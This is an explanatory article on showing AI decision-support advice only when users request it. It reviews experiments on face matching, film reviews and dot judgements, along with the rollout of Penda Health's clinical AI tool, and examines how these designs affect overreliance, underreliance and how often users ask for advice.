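# Showing AI Advice Only When the User Asks for It

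## What advice on request is and why it was expected to help

Advice on request means hiding a decision-support system's recommendation until the user asks for it. Such a system recommends an answer, such as a diagnosis or a loan decision, and a person makes the final decision. Usually the recommendation appears on the screen together with the case. Hiding it at first is meant to help people think for themselves before seeing it and copy fewer of the system's mistakes.

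Checking photo ID is a simple example. A border guard or shop assistant has to decide whether two faces belong to the same person, and people are not especially good at this. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates of 10 to 20% under ideal conditions, even for professionals. A second study, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), showed 80 people 160 pairs of greyscale photographs. For half of the pairs, an AI verdict of "match" or "mismatch" appeared next to the faces. For the other half, participants saw only the faces and could either answer straight away or press a key to see the verdict first. The verdicts came from an openly available face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how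 often, and they got no feedback after each answer. When they had the choice, they pressed the key on about a quarter of those pairs.

### The displays

The version with the key is an on-demand display, which hides the AI's advice until the user takes some action to see it. The version with the verdict next to the faces is an always-on display, which some papers call concurrent advice. Two other designs also hold the advice back. In an answer-first display, the user must record a decision before the advice appears, and may then change it. In a delayed display, the advice appears after a fixed wait, and the user doesn't have to ask for it or record a decision first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) used a delayed display that spent 30 seconds showing a message about the AI processing an image before it showed the suggestion.

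Papers use different names for showing the advice after the user has answered. Buçinca and colleagues call their version "update", and *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls the same order a human-first workflow.

With an on-demand display, the user can finish a case without seeing the advice, whereas a standard answer-first display shows it every time. The on-demand display also doesn't require the user to think about the case before asking. Someone who presses the key as soon as a case appears is in effect using an always-on display with one extra keystroke.

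### Overreliance and underreliance

Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes. The labels below are the ones Kokje and colleagues use.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts it** | Appropriate acceptance | Overreliance |
| **The user rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the same definitions and separates reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is what people do with a particular piece of advice. A person who has little trust in a system may still have to use it.

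The table applies only when the user has seen the advice. With an on-demand display, the user often hasn't, and one who answers wrongly without asking has neither accepted nor rejected the advice. Some researchers count such an error as underreliance if the unseen advice was right. It is better to count it separately, because preventing it requires giving users a reason to look at the advice, rather than a reason to believe good advice they saw and dismissed.

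### Where the idea came from

Designers first tried to reduce overreliance by adding explanations, expecting that users who could see the AI's reasoning would notice when it was faulty. By 2021 the results were disappointing. Buçinca and colleagues attributed this to the effort of checking every explanation, which leads people to rely instead on a general impression of the AI's competence. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. If so, better explanations will not help much until something gets people to read them.

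Buçinca and colleagues drew on cognitive forcing functions from medicine. These are design features that interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision and make the person think. Examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs (deliberate pauses before a doctor settles on a diagnosis) and instructions to rule out an alternative explicitly. The background is dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic judgement ("System 1") from slow, deliberate reasoning ("System 2"). Fast judgement works well most of the time, including for experts, but it errs in predictable ways. Medical schools teach clinicians about these errors in advance, but the studies that Buçinca and colleagues cite suggest that an interruption at the time of the decision improves diagnosis more.

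Buçinca and colleagues brought forcing functions into AI-assisted decisions with an experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They tested showing the AI's advice on request, showing it only after people had given their own answer, and showing it after a delay. They described the on-request display as only a "light form" of forcing function. A doctor has to fill in a mandatory checklist before moving on, but a person can press a button for advice immediately, or never press it, without thinking. The on-request display therefore gives people an opportunity to think but doesn't require them to.

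### Why it might help

One argument for advice on request is that it can reduce anchoring, the tendency of an initial reference point to pull later judgements towards it. An always-on display can anchor users to the AI's verdict before they have properly looked at the case, whereas a verdict cannot anchor them while it is hidden. Telling people to disregard the verdict does not seem to be enough. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann in which AI judgements influenced participants who had been told to ignore them. However, the best evidence Buçinca and colleagues offer for the anchoring argument comes from work on answer-first displays, where people made an unaided decision before seeing the recommendation. The result applies to on-demand displays only to the extent that users form a view before they request the advice.

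Advice on request was also expected to get more attention. People who ask for advice presumably want to know what it says, so they should read it more carefully than advice that appears on every screen. This was a hypothesis in 2021, but it now has some direct support. *To Solicit or Not to Solicit?* (2025), a large randomized study, found that people who received AI assistance only on request engaged more critically with the advice.

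Another reason to expect advice on request to help is that people may resist advice they didn't ask for. Psychologists use the word reactance for the state a person enters when something threatens their freedom to choose. The person wants to win that freedom back, and often does so by doing the thing under threat. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004), the study usually cited for reactance to advice, reports four pencil-and-paper experiments with American undergraduates. In the first, 130 students read about four invented granola bars, two of them clearly better than the others on taste and calories. They then read a recommendation for or against one of the bars and made their choice. When a health magazine recommended against one of the two good bars, 93% chose it, compared with 71% when the magazine recommended it. The expert advice moved students' choices in the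 opposite direction, while a recommendation from an ordinary participant in a taste test at a shopping mall made no significant difference.

The later experiments tested whether reactance was the cause. Students who expected to receive the bar they picked chose the criticised one 95% of the time, against 44% of students who expected a bar drawn at random. That fits the theory, because a person with no real choice has no freedom to defend. In the third and fourth experiments, the backlash came mostly from students whose questionnaire answers showed a general dislike of restrictions. When the choice was between cars instead of granola bars, 92% of these students chose the model the expert had advised against, compared with about half of the others.

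These experiments support on-demand displays less than their frequent citation suggests. Every student got the advice unasked, so the experiments don't compare solicited with unsolicited advice. The choices were also matters of taste with no right answer, unlike judging whether two photographs show the same man. Most importantly, the advice came after the students had formed a preference. Fitzsimons and Lehmann doubt that the result extends to advice that arrives before or while people make up their minds, which is when an always-on display gives it. If anything, the experiments are a reason for caution about answer-first displays, where uninvited advice can contradict an answer the user has already recorded.

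Other studies compare advice that people asked for with advice they did not. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes*, which studied advice between humans using a survey and a hypothetical scenario, found that recipients of unsolicited advice rated it as less useful and were less likely to act on it. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, ran two experiments on AI help with 761 and 571 American workers. Participants imagined that they were preparing a presentation and either asked an AI for help or were offered it unprompted. Unrequested help made people question their own competence more, and those who felt more threatened in this way were less willing to accept it. The effect was small: how the help arrived explained roughly 1 to 2% of the variation in how threatened people felt. Participants also reported only what they would do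 in an imagined situation. An AI that offered help and waited for permission was no less threatening than one that drafted the slides without asking. A pop-up asking whether the user would like some advice may therefore lose the benefit of a button that the user can press to request it.

The resistance argument also addresses a different problem from the anchoring argument. People who resist unsolicited advice will resist it whether it is right or wrong. Removing the resistance should make them accept more advice of both kinds, which should reduce underreliance but could increase overreliance.

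The last argument is that people may ask for advice when a case is hard for them and decide alone when it is easy. Advice would then go where it can help most, and the AI's errors on easy cases would not mislead anyone. Research on advice between people mildly supports this. *Seeking advice* cites studies in which people relied more on advice when they knew less about the question and when the task was harder, but those studies measured how much weight people gave to advice, not whether they sought it. Help on demand also requires users to recognise that they need help, as *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) points out, so people who are confidently wrong will not ask for it.

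### Why it might not

The same reasoning suggests that people may rely more on advice they asked for. Someone who asks because they cannot decide has little basis for rejecting the answer. In the face-matching experiment, participants agreed with the AI more often when they had requested its verdict than when it appeared without a request, although Kokje and colleagues attribute most of the difference to correct verdicts. Showing advice only on request could therefore lead people to see fewer wrong recommendations but accept a larger share of the wrong ones they see.

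The other worry is that users will miss correct advice they needed. With the face-matching figures, the model would get 925 of 1,000 pairs right and 75 wrong, and a user would ask for advice on 26.5% of the pairs. If users ask just as often when the model is right as when it is wrong, they would see about 245 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. They would miss about 680 correct answers and avoid about 55 wrong ones.

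Whether hiding the verdicts until the user asks reduces errors depends on how accurate the user is alone. Suppose a user would copy any verdict shown. On the pairs where this user did not ask, showing the verdicts would produce an error rate of 7.5%, the same as the model's. Hiding them helps only if the user's unaided error rate on those pairs is lower. The usual human rate of 10 to 20% is higher, but it covers both hard and easy pairs, and the pairs where people don't ask should be the easier ones. The case for hiding the verdicts therefore depends heavily on people knowing when to ask. It also weakens as the AI improves. Some face-recognition systems are close to perfect on good images, and hiding their verdicts would help only if users were about as accurate on the pairs where they didn't ask.

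### What a designer has to find out

None of these arguments can be settled in general, because they depend on how a particular group of users behaves. A designer needs to know how often users ask, when they ask, and whether they check the advice or simply adopt it. If they almost never ask, the tool is close to having no AI in it, and if they nearly always ask, it is an always-on display with an extra step. If their requests are unrelated to how uncertain they are, they miss correct advice when they need it. Asking also takes time and interrupts the work, and it may affect how people feel about the tool even when their results do not suffer. Luo and colleagues compared a help button with help that appeared automatically after a pause whose length the user had set. People solved puzzles about equally well with either, but those with the automatic help thought better of the AI.

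## Choosing what to hide and how the user calls it up

An on-demand display can hide the AI's recommendation, or it can show the recommendation and hide only something that helps the user judge it, such as a confidence score, an explanation or a second opinion. The designer also has to decide whether the user can ask straight away or only after recording an answer, and whether asking is free. Each choice changes who asks and why, and so how they use the information.

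### The recommendation or the detail behind it

Hiding only the explanation cannot prevent anchoring, because the user sees the AI's verdict from the start, but there may be other reasons to do it. *Teaming with AI* (Papenkordt, 2025), a dissertation on how non-experts use AI recommendations, suggests that explaining every case may overload people with information. There is also the hope, as with advice itself, that people will read an explanation more carefully if they asked for it.

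When the system hides only the detail, users who never ask for it still see every recommendation and can still copy the AI's mistakes. If requests are rare, users therefore miss less advice than they would with a hidden recommendation, but the design does little to reduce overreliance.

### A hidden similarity score

Kokje and colleagues tested hidden detail in a second face-matching experiment, with 77 people in the analysis. The face-recognition model measures a distance between two faces, and the researchers subtracted this from one to get a similarity score, so a distance of 0.75 became a similarity of 25%. They told participants that the AI classed any pair scoring above 60% as a match. The score therefore showed how far a pair was from the cutoff, and a pair at 62% had only just counted as a match.

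Each participant judged 160 pairs with the AI's verdict always visible. For half of the pairs, the score appeared alongside the verdict, and for the other half, participants had to press a key to see it. They pressed it on 12.6% of those pairs, less than half as often as people in the first experiment had asked for the verdict.

Participants asked for the score on 19.9% of the pairs where the verdict was wrong and 12.0% of those where it was right, so they had some sense of when the AI had made a mistake. But wrong verdicts were rare. The percentages work out to roughly 680 requests about correct verdicts and 90 about wrong ones, so the verdict was still right 88% of the time when someone asked for the score.

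People who asked for the score then followed the AI less, so on pairs where its verdict was right, the odds of a correct answer were about 30% lower after a request than when the score was shown by default (odds ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.93).

Kokje and colleagues' results don't establish their abstract's conclusion that showing similarity scores on demand reduced overreliance compared with always showing them. Evidence of such a reduction has to come from the pairs where the AI's verdict was wrong. On those pairs, average accuracy was highest when participants had asked for the score, but the difference was not significant. Agreement with the AI fell significantly across right and wrong verdicts together, but most of the verdicts were right.

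It is unclear whether showing the score only on request helps or hurts accuracy when the AI's verdict is wrong. The researchers' regression adjusts for differences between participants and between face pairs. Combining its coefficients gives odds of a correct answer after a request that are about 0.92 times the odds with an always-visible score, which is slightly worse. The simple average may be higher after a request because people asked for scores on pairs where the AI's mistake was easy to spot, rather than because the score helped. About 90 such decisions, spread over 12 face pairs, are too few to settle the matter, and Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment probably had too few wrong verdicts to detect an effect.

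Participants chose when to ask but not which display they got, so the fairest comparison is between all the pairs in one display and all those in the other. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays, either overall or for right and wrong verdicts separately.

The score itself may also have contributed to the poor result. It was easy to understand but did not explain the verdict, and Kokje and colleagues cite three earlier face-matching studies in which similarity scores did not reduce overreliance. A poor result with this score is therefore weak evidence against hiding a more informative one until the user asks for it.

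### A hidden second opinion

Unlike a similarity score, a second opinion gives the user a judgement from someone who looked at the case independently of the AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on second opinions with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. They always saw the AI's verdict, which was right on 15 of the 20.

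In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another worker's judgement on every review. When these peers usually agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, participants would avoid about 3 errors per 100 reviews by rejecting more wrong verdicts, but make between 4 and 5 new ones by rejecting more correct verdicts. With effects of this size, the second opinion would raise accuracy only if the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time. Lu and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy.

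They hoped that a request button would improve the trade-off, because people might ask mainly when the AI was wrong. In their third experiment, with 336 people, a control group saw only the AI's verdict, while two other groups could also click a button to see a peer's judgement. The peers had agreed with the AI on about 77% of the reviews in one group and on only 30% in the other. The second set of peers must have been poor advisers, because when there are two possible answers and the AI is right on 75% of cases, someone who agrees with it on 30% of them can be right on 55% at most.

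Only 34.0% of the group with the agreeing peers and 38.8% of the group with the disagreeing peers ever used the button to ask for a second opinion. Those who did ask used it on between 37% and 51% of the reviews, and only slightly more often when the AI was wrong.

Across all participants, having the button increased underreliance in both groups. Overreliance appeared to fall, but neither that change nor the change in accuracy was significant. The optional second opinion therefore had the same drawback as the compulsory one without a clear benefit, although it did not add decision time as the compulsory one did.

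Lu and colleagues then looked only at the people who had asked at least once. These askers had less education and knew less about programming than people who never asked, so comparing them with the whole control group would not have been a fair comparison. The researchers therefore used propensity score matching. They built a statistical model that predicted which group each person was in from characteristics such as age, gender, education and score on a short test of reflective thinking. They then paired each asker with the control participant whose predicted probability was closest. The same control participant could be matched with several askers.

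The 31 askers in the group with the agreeing peers accepted 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts, while their matches accepted 61%. Underreliance did not increase significantly. The askers' accuracy was 73% and their matches' was 69%, which is not a significant difference. Each person saw only five wrong verdicts, so the lower overreliance means that each asker caught, on average, less than one more mistake. The 44 askers in the other group also accepted fewer wrong verdicts than their matches, but they rejected more correct ones.

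The result for the 31 askers is the most favourable evidence here for hiding detail, but it is weak. Matching can only balance characteristics that the researchers measured, and they did not measure how much people doubted the AI or how seriously they took the task. The data also don't identify which people in the control group would have asked for second opinions if they could. If askers were more careful than people of the same age and education, they would have caught more of the AI's mistakes even without a second opinion.

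Participants in this experiment probably differed a lot in how carefully they worked. The median participant finished everything in 186 seconds. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, and that person had about nine seconds for each, far too little to read one. Anyone who stopped to request and consider another opinion may have been making an unusual effort.

Underreliance rose significantly in the whole group with the agreeing peers but not among the 31 members who asked for second opinions, even though the other two thirds of the group saw none. That subgroup may have been too small to show the increase. Alternatively, people who never pressed the button may have rejected more correct verdicts too, perhaps because being offered a second opinion made them think the verdict needed checking. Chance differences between the groups could also explain the result.

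The third experiment had no group that always saw the second opinion, so it didn't directly test whether hiding one is better than displaying it. A designer who wants second opinions to reduce overreliance has clearer evidence for showing them every time, though this also increases underreliance.

### Indecision and suspicion

In the face-matching experiments, people followed the AI more after asking for its verdict but less after asking for its similarity score. Kokje and colleagues' explanation is that people ask for a hidden verdict when they are undecided, and for the similarity score when they doubt a verdict they can already see.

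The explanation makes sense given what users know when they ask. An undecided user who asks for a hidden verdict has no opinion for it to contradict. When the word "match" is already visible, a user who agrees with it has little reason to look up a score. The user most likely to ask is one who thinks the faces look different and so already disagrees with the AI.

Suspicion of this kind helps only if disagreement with the AI is a good sign that the AI is wrong, which it usually isn't when the AI is more accurate than the user. In a third experiment, Kokje and colleagues had 86 people judge each pair before seeing any verdict. Their first answers contradicted 74.4% of the AI's wrong predictions but only 10.6% of its correct ones. At those rates, if the AI were right on 925 of 1,000 pairs, users would disagree with it about 56 times when it was wrong and 98 times when it was right. A user who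 kept their own answer in every disagreement would be wrong in nearly two thirds of them.

This account has a gap because Kokje and colleagues inferred the motives from what people did after asking and didn't record how confident people were beforehand. The account also doesn't fit every kind of hidden detail. In *Navigating Transparency*, Papenkordt (2024) studied explanations shown on request and found that people who asked for them relied on the AI more, even though its recommendation was always visible.

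That experiment gave 151 people ten difficult classification tasks with an AI recommendation for each. Participants could ask for an explanation in words, and one of the two groups also saw a number showing how certain the AI was. Papenkordt planted one wrong recommendation, in the fourth task. About half of the participants in each group never asked for an explanation. Those who did ask took longer to decide and rejected less correct advice, but they did not become reliably better at spotting the planted error.

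The evidence on overreliance is thin because each person saw only one wrong recommendation. Papenkordt also did not randomly assign participants to receive explanations automatically or on request. Those who received them automatically came from an earlier experiment with the same tasks, which weakens the comparison. As with the second opinions, people who chose to ask may have differed from those who didn't.

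Still, there are two plausible reasons why reliance went up here and down with the similarity scores. First, the tasks were deliberately hard for non-experts, so many participants may have had no firm view from which to doubt the AI. They may have asked because they were still undecided after seeing the recommendation. Second, the content was different. A verbal explanation gives reasons to accept the recommendation, whereas a similarity score gives none and a second opinion may contradict the AI. In the earlier experiment, with 441 participants, Papenkordt and two co-authors found that verbal explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, while numerical certainty tended to be better at helping them detect its errors.

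So the user's reason for asking does not determine the result alone. A fluent explanation may still persuade a sceptical user, and an undecided user may need something other than an argument for the AI's answer. When the recommendation is hidden, the main danger is that the user accepts whatever appears, so it would make sense to reveal it alongside information that could expose an error. When only the detail is hidden, the danger depends on what that detail is. A score with no explanation may leave unjustified suspicion as strong as justified suspicion, while a persuasive explanation may remove both.

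### Before or after a first answer

Requiring users to give their own answer before they can ask for advice is meant to stop them from asking before they have looked at the case. This combines an on-demand display with an answer-first one. The experiments on order below do not test that combination, because participants in them could not choose whether to see the advice. They show how much seeing the evidence earlier changes the effect of what comes later.

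In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the AI summaries of customer reviews that Amazon shows on its product pages. They asked 278 people to imagine buying four products, including a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. Participants read a product description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews, with either the summary or the reviews first. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers had edited each summary into a positive and a negative version about the same features.

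A summary moved people's attitude to a product about 0.9 points toward the opinion it gave when it came before the reviews, but only about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes affected their judgements more.

This result supports showing people the evidence before the AI's summary of it, but only as a way to reduce the AI's influence. Wang and colleagues measured opinions about products, which have no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether people resisted bad summaries more than good ones. If delaying a summary reduces its influence regardless of its quality, the delay will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

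Requiring a first answer looks less promising in experiments where the task has a correct answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 300 people to predict from university records whether students would graduate or drop out. Half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and half had to make their own prediction first. The AI's predictions were simulated and wrong for 4 of the 15 students. People in an earlier trial of the task had been right about 70% of the time without help, so the AI was only slightly better than they were. Answering first increased overreliance in this task.

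Spillner and colleagues also varied whether the AI gave an explanation, which listed the three facts about the student that best supported its prediction. Explanations raised people's reported trust only when they had answered first. Designers therefore can't assume that an explanation will have the same effect in both orders.

The third face-matching experiment showed a similar problem. The AI's verdict appeared only after people had given their first answer, and only if it contradicted them. When contradicted, people who had been right kept their answer 84% of the time and those who had been wrong kept theirs 41% of the time, so they could to some extent tell good corrections from bad ones. But when a person and the AI made the same mistake, no verdict appeared to prompt a second look. People agreed with a wrong prediction on 2.8% of all pairs, compared with 2.1% when the verdict was always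 visible. They did better on pairs where the AI was right, and overall accuracy was about the same.

These results conflict with some earlier work. Spillner and colleagues cite a study of veterinary radiologists who agreed with the AI less often when they had to answer first. Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance with an answer-first display than with immediate advice and an explanation. The effect seems to depend on the task. Requiring an answer before a request is useful because it records what users thought before the advice could influence them. But it adds a step to every case, including those where the user never wants advice, and there is not enough evidence to assume that the step will reduce overreliance.

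### Free or at a price

A tool can make users pay, wait or do some extra work before it shows advice. Experimenters sometimes charge for advice to see how much people want it, but a working tool is more likely to impose a delay or require a short form, which would be meant to discourage people from asking out of habit.

In the experiments on hidden detail, most people asked rarely or not at all, even though asking carried no penalty and they could gain from doing well. Lu and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct answer to people who got more than 65% right, and Kokje and colleagues paid one to the top 10% of performers. Papenkordt's explanation is that reading and thinking about extra information takes effort, which people avoid unless they expect it to be worthwhile, and that non-experts are not very good at judging when it will be.

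An additional charge makes more sense for a hidden recommendation than for hidden detail. Charging for the recommendation gives users a reason to try the case themselves. If the recommendation is already visible, users can copy it for free and are charged only for checking it, which the designer wants them to do. Papenkordt instead suggests showing explanations automatically when the AI is very uncertain or the stakes are high. Users would not have to recognise when they needed an explanation, but the designer would need an AI whose uncertainty is a reliable guide to its mistakes.

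## Estimating how often people will ask

The request rate is the share of cases in which a user asks to see the hidden advice. It limits how much the AI can help, so a designer would like to know it before building the display. Published rates are only a rough guide because they come from a handful of experiments on very different tasks and range from about one case in eight to four in five.

In most of these experiments, participants only had to press a key or click to ask for advice. But in *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung, 2021), participants judged which of two boxes held more dots and then had to give up a point if they wanted to hear a simulated adviser's opinion.

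| Task | What people could ask for | Who could ask | Cost of asking | Request rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching (Kokje and colleagues) | The AI's verdict | 80 online participants | A key press | 26.5% |
| Face matching (Kokje and colleagues) | A similarity score, with the verdict already visible | 77 online participants | A key press | 12.6% |
| Judging film reviews (Lu and colleagues) | Another person's opinion, with the AI's verdict already visible | About 200 online workers | A click | Roughly 13 to 20% |
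| Dot counting (Pescetelli and colleagues) | A simulated adviser's opinion, after a first answer | 24 people in Oxford | 1 point, when a right answer earned 5 | 25% (individuals from 1% to 79%) |
| Event planning | Help from generative AI | – | – | 81% |

The film-review rate is an estimate. It is the share of workers who ever used the button (34 to 39%) multiplied by the share of reviews on which those workers used it (37 to 51%).

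Event planning differs from the other tasks because it is open-ended, and a generative AI can contribute ideas or text instead of a verdict that the user accepts or rejects. The 81% is therefore a poor guide to how often people would ask for AI advice on a diagnosis or a face match.

### Why an average misleads

Users ask for advice in about a quarter of cases on average, but few individual users may ask at close to that rate. In the dot-counting experiment, one person bought advice on 1% of occasions and another on 79%. Roughly two thirds of the workers in Lu and colleagues' study never asked for a second opinion, and about half of Papenkordt's participants never asked for an explanation.

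These differences are hard to predict from people's general confidence. Pescetelli and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's average confidence and how often they bought advice. People who bought more advice tended to give more accurate final answers (a correlation of 0.76). The program kept adjusting the number of dots to hold everyone's accuracy without help at about the same level, so the advice itself probably explains much of that correlation.

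The spread in request rates across users matters for design. Suppose two groups each have 100 users, and each user handles 100 cases. Working alone, every user would get 15 cases wrong, and the AI would be right on 12 of those 15. Everyone in the first group asks for advice on 25 cases, while in the second group 25 users ask on every case and 75 never ask. Both groups have a request rate of 25%.

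In the first group, 25 requests are more than enough to cover a user's 15 mistakes. If people asked at the right moments, they could see correct advice on all 1,200 mistakes that the AI could fix. In the second group, they could see it on at most 300, because people who never press the button make the other 900.

The first group needs help deciding when to ask, and feedback on mistakes they made when they didn't ask might be enough. Better timing would not help the second group, which includes people who always ask and people who never do. Those who always ask see the advice as often as if it were always displayed, so hiding it does not protect them from copying the AI's errors. The designer has to find out why the others never ask, and perhaps show them the most important advice automatically.

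The spread also affects how large a pilot study should be. The participants who could ask for a face verdict made 6,400 decisions in total. The margin of error on the 26.5% would be about one percentage point if those decisions were independent, but about ten points if each person either always asked or never did, because the sample would then effectively be 80 people. The actual margin is presumably somewhere in between. Adding users to a pilot therefore improves the estimate more than adding cases per user, and the pilot should report how many people never ask and how many nearly always do.

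### What might change the rate

Few of these experiments changed one factor at a time and measured the effect on requests for advice. Pescetelli and colleagues did this for task difficulty by giving the same people easy and hard dot judgements. People's first answers were right 76% of the time on the easy judgements and 66% on the hard ones. Difficulty did not predict whether people asked for advice once the analysis controlled for confidence.

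People may still ask for advice more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. Difficulty can lower confidence, and lower confidence did predict requests. The two difficulty levels also felt similar to the participants, whose confidence averaged 18 on the easy judgements and 16 on the hard ones, on a 50-point scale. The difference could be much larger in a workplace where some cases are trivial and others baffle everyone.

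Each request for advice took one point off a participant's score throughout the experiment. A right answer earned five points and a wrong one lost five, so correcting a mistake was worth ten. The adviser was about ten percentage points more accurate than the participants, so following its advice gained about one point on average, which only offset the deduction. Someone who asked for advice every time and followed it could expect to score no better than someone who never asked. A request rate of 25% therefore does not show that people asked too little.

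Comparing that 25% with the 26.5% for free face verdicts can't show whether a small price makes a difference, because the two experiments also differed in the task, in how much better the adviser was than the user, and in whether people had to answer first. A proper test would vary the price within one task. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* describes an experiment that varied the points deducted for extra information, but that information was a second, clearer look at the dots rather than advice.

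Charging for advice could also change how people use it. Pescetelli and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Gino in which people gave more weight to advice they had paid for. If that holds for AI, charging could reduce how many wrong recommendations people see but make people more likely to accept the ones they do see.

The effect of what is hidden on how often people ask is also an inference, but a better-supported one. People asked for face verdicts about twice as often as for similarity scores, even though the task, the face-recognition model and the effort of asking were the same. However, these were separate experiments, with different participants who were not randomly assigned to one or the other.

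Trust should matter too, since people presumably ask more often once they have learned that an adviser is reliable. Lu and colleagues came closest to testing this, and found that similar shares of workers asked at least once whether or not their peers usually agreed with the AI. But workers could find out how often their peers agreed only by asking, so this had little chance to affect whether they asked at all.

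None of the experiments on faces, film reviews or dots tested time pressure. Pescetelli and colleagues made every round the same length, whether or not people bought advice, to remove one source of it. In most jobs, skipping advice saves time, so busy staff may ask less often than participants in that experiment did.

### Advice that clinicians have to look up

Medicine has a longer record with this problem, because hospitals and clinics have used decision-support software for decades. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) reviewed 70 studies from randomised trials and found that the systems improved clinical practice in nearly 70% of them. Systems that gave advice automatically as part of the clinician's normal work were more likely to succeed, even after the analysis allowed for other features.

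This review measured whether practice improved, not how often anyone opened the software. People often cite it as evidence that clinicians neglect systems they have to consult, which is a plausible but unmeasured explanation of the result. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (2013), a later analysis of 162 randomised trials, also judged systems by their effects on care or on patients. To find actual request rates, we have to look at individual tools.

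AI Consult is one of the best-documented examples. Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced it in February 2024. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. In the first version, the clinical officer clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a type of feedback, and read a response from a large language model.

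Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied the records of all consultations from February to October 2024 and collected the views of 42 staff. According to their preprint, clinicians used the tool in 56,050 of 258,106 visits (21.7%), but the rate rose from 4% to 47% over the eight months. A designer who had measured the rate only in the first few weeks would have badly underestimated later use.

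Use also differed between clinics that same year, even with the same tool and employer. In September, staff used AI Consult in 80.6% of consultations at the Kangemi clinic and 40.7% at Umoja 2, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026).

The staff said they had grown more confident in the tool over time and that a case's complexity influenced whether they used it. Penda was also encouraging them to use it. All of this may have raised the rate, but without a comparison group there is no way to tell how much each factor contributed.

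### Why Penda stopped waiting for requests

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that checks every visit automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that the first version had reached only about 60% of visits, and that clinicians often did not act on correct feedback. The quality of the advice was apparently not the obstacle. Penda's own quality team rated the tool's responses in 100 randomly chosen cases and judged 85 good or outstanding and none harmful.

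OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes the limited uptake to the need to request help and to the interruption this caused during the visit. In Park's *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics* (2025), Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, says uptake was also limited because clinicians did not always have time to read the text and often felt they didn't need it.

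The new version reviews the record whenever a clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the medications. It shows a green tick if it finds no concerns, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician can open or ignore the bell, but must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing. Penda therefore kept advice on request for moderate concerns and made it automatic for serious ones. This differs slightly from an always-on display because the AI comments on what the clinician has already written.

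Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent physicians reviewed visits from March and April 2025 and found that clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The study compared the new version with no AI at all, so it does not show how much better automatic advice is than advice shown at the press of a button.

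Clinicians did not always act on advice that appeared automatically. At first, those with the tool finished 35 to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved. The rate was about the same among colleagues whose software recorded the alerts without showing them. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached staff, and told each clinician how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

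*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with a less encouraging result for patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the automatic version, and added no incentives to use it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, which was not a significant difference. Reviewers rated the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. They also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of them safe and appropriate, yet clinicians did not follow the advice at all in 23% of those cases. Automatic advice therefore solves the problem of people not asking, but some will still disregard it, and better records may not measurably improve health.

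### When users do not know they need help

A low request rate does no harm if people skip the advice only on cases they would get right without it. However, Obong'o and colleagues warn in a preprint that overconfident users are liable to underuse a tool that waits for requests, and they recommend looking for alternatives. Their evidence is usage records and staff accounts, which cannot show whether clinicians made more mistakes in the visits where they didn't ask.

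The silent checks from 2025 give some idea of what could go unseen. Among clinicians without access, the software's first check of at least one part of the visit was red in 45 to 50% of visits. Not every alert meant a mistake, but physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended with a green tick.

If 45 of every 100 visits would produce a red alert, and clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice in 47 of the 100 regardless of need, they would miss about 24 of the 45 alerts. They would miss fewer if they tended to ask on the visits that would produce an alert, and more if the serious problems were mostly ones they had not noticed.

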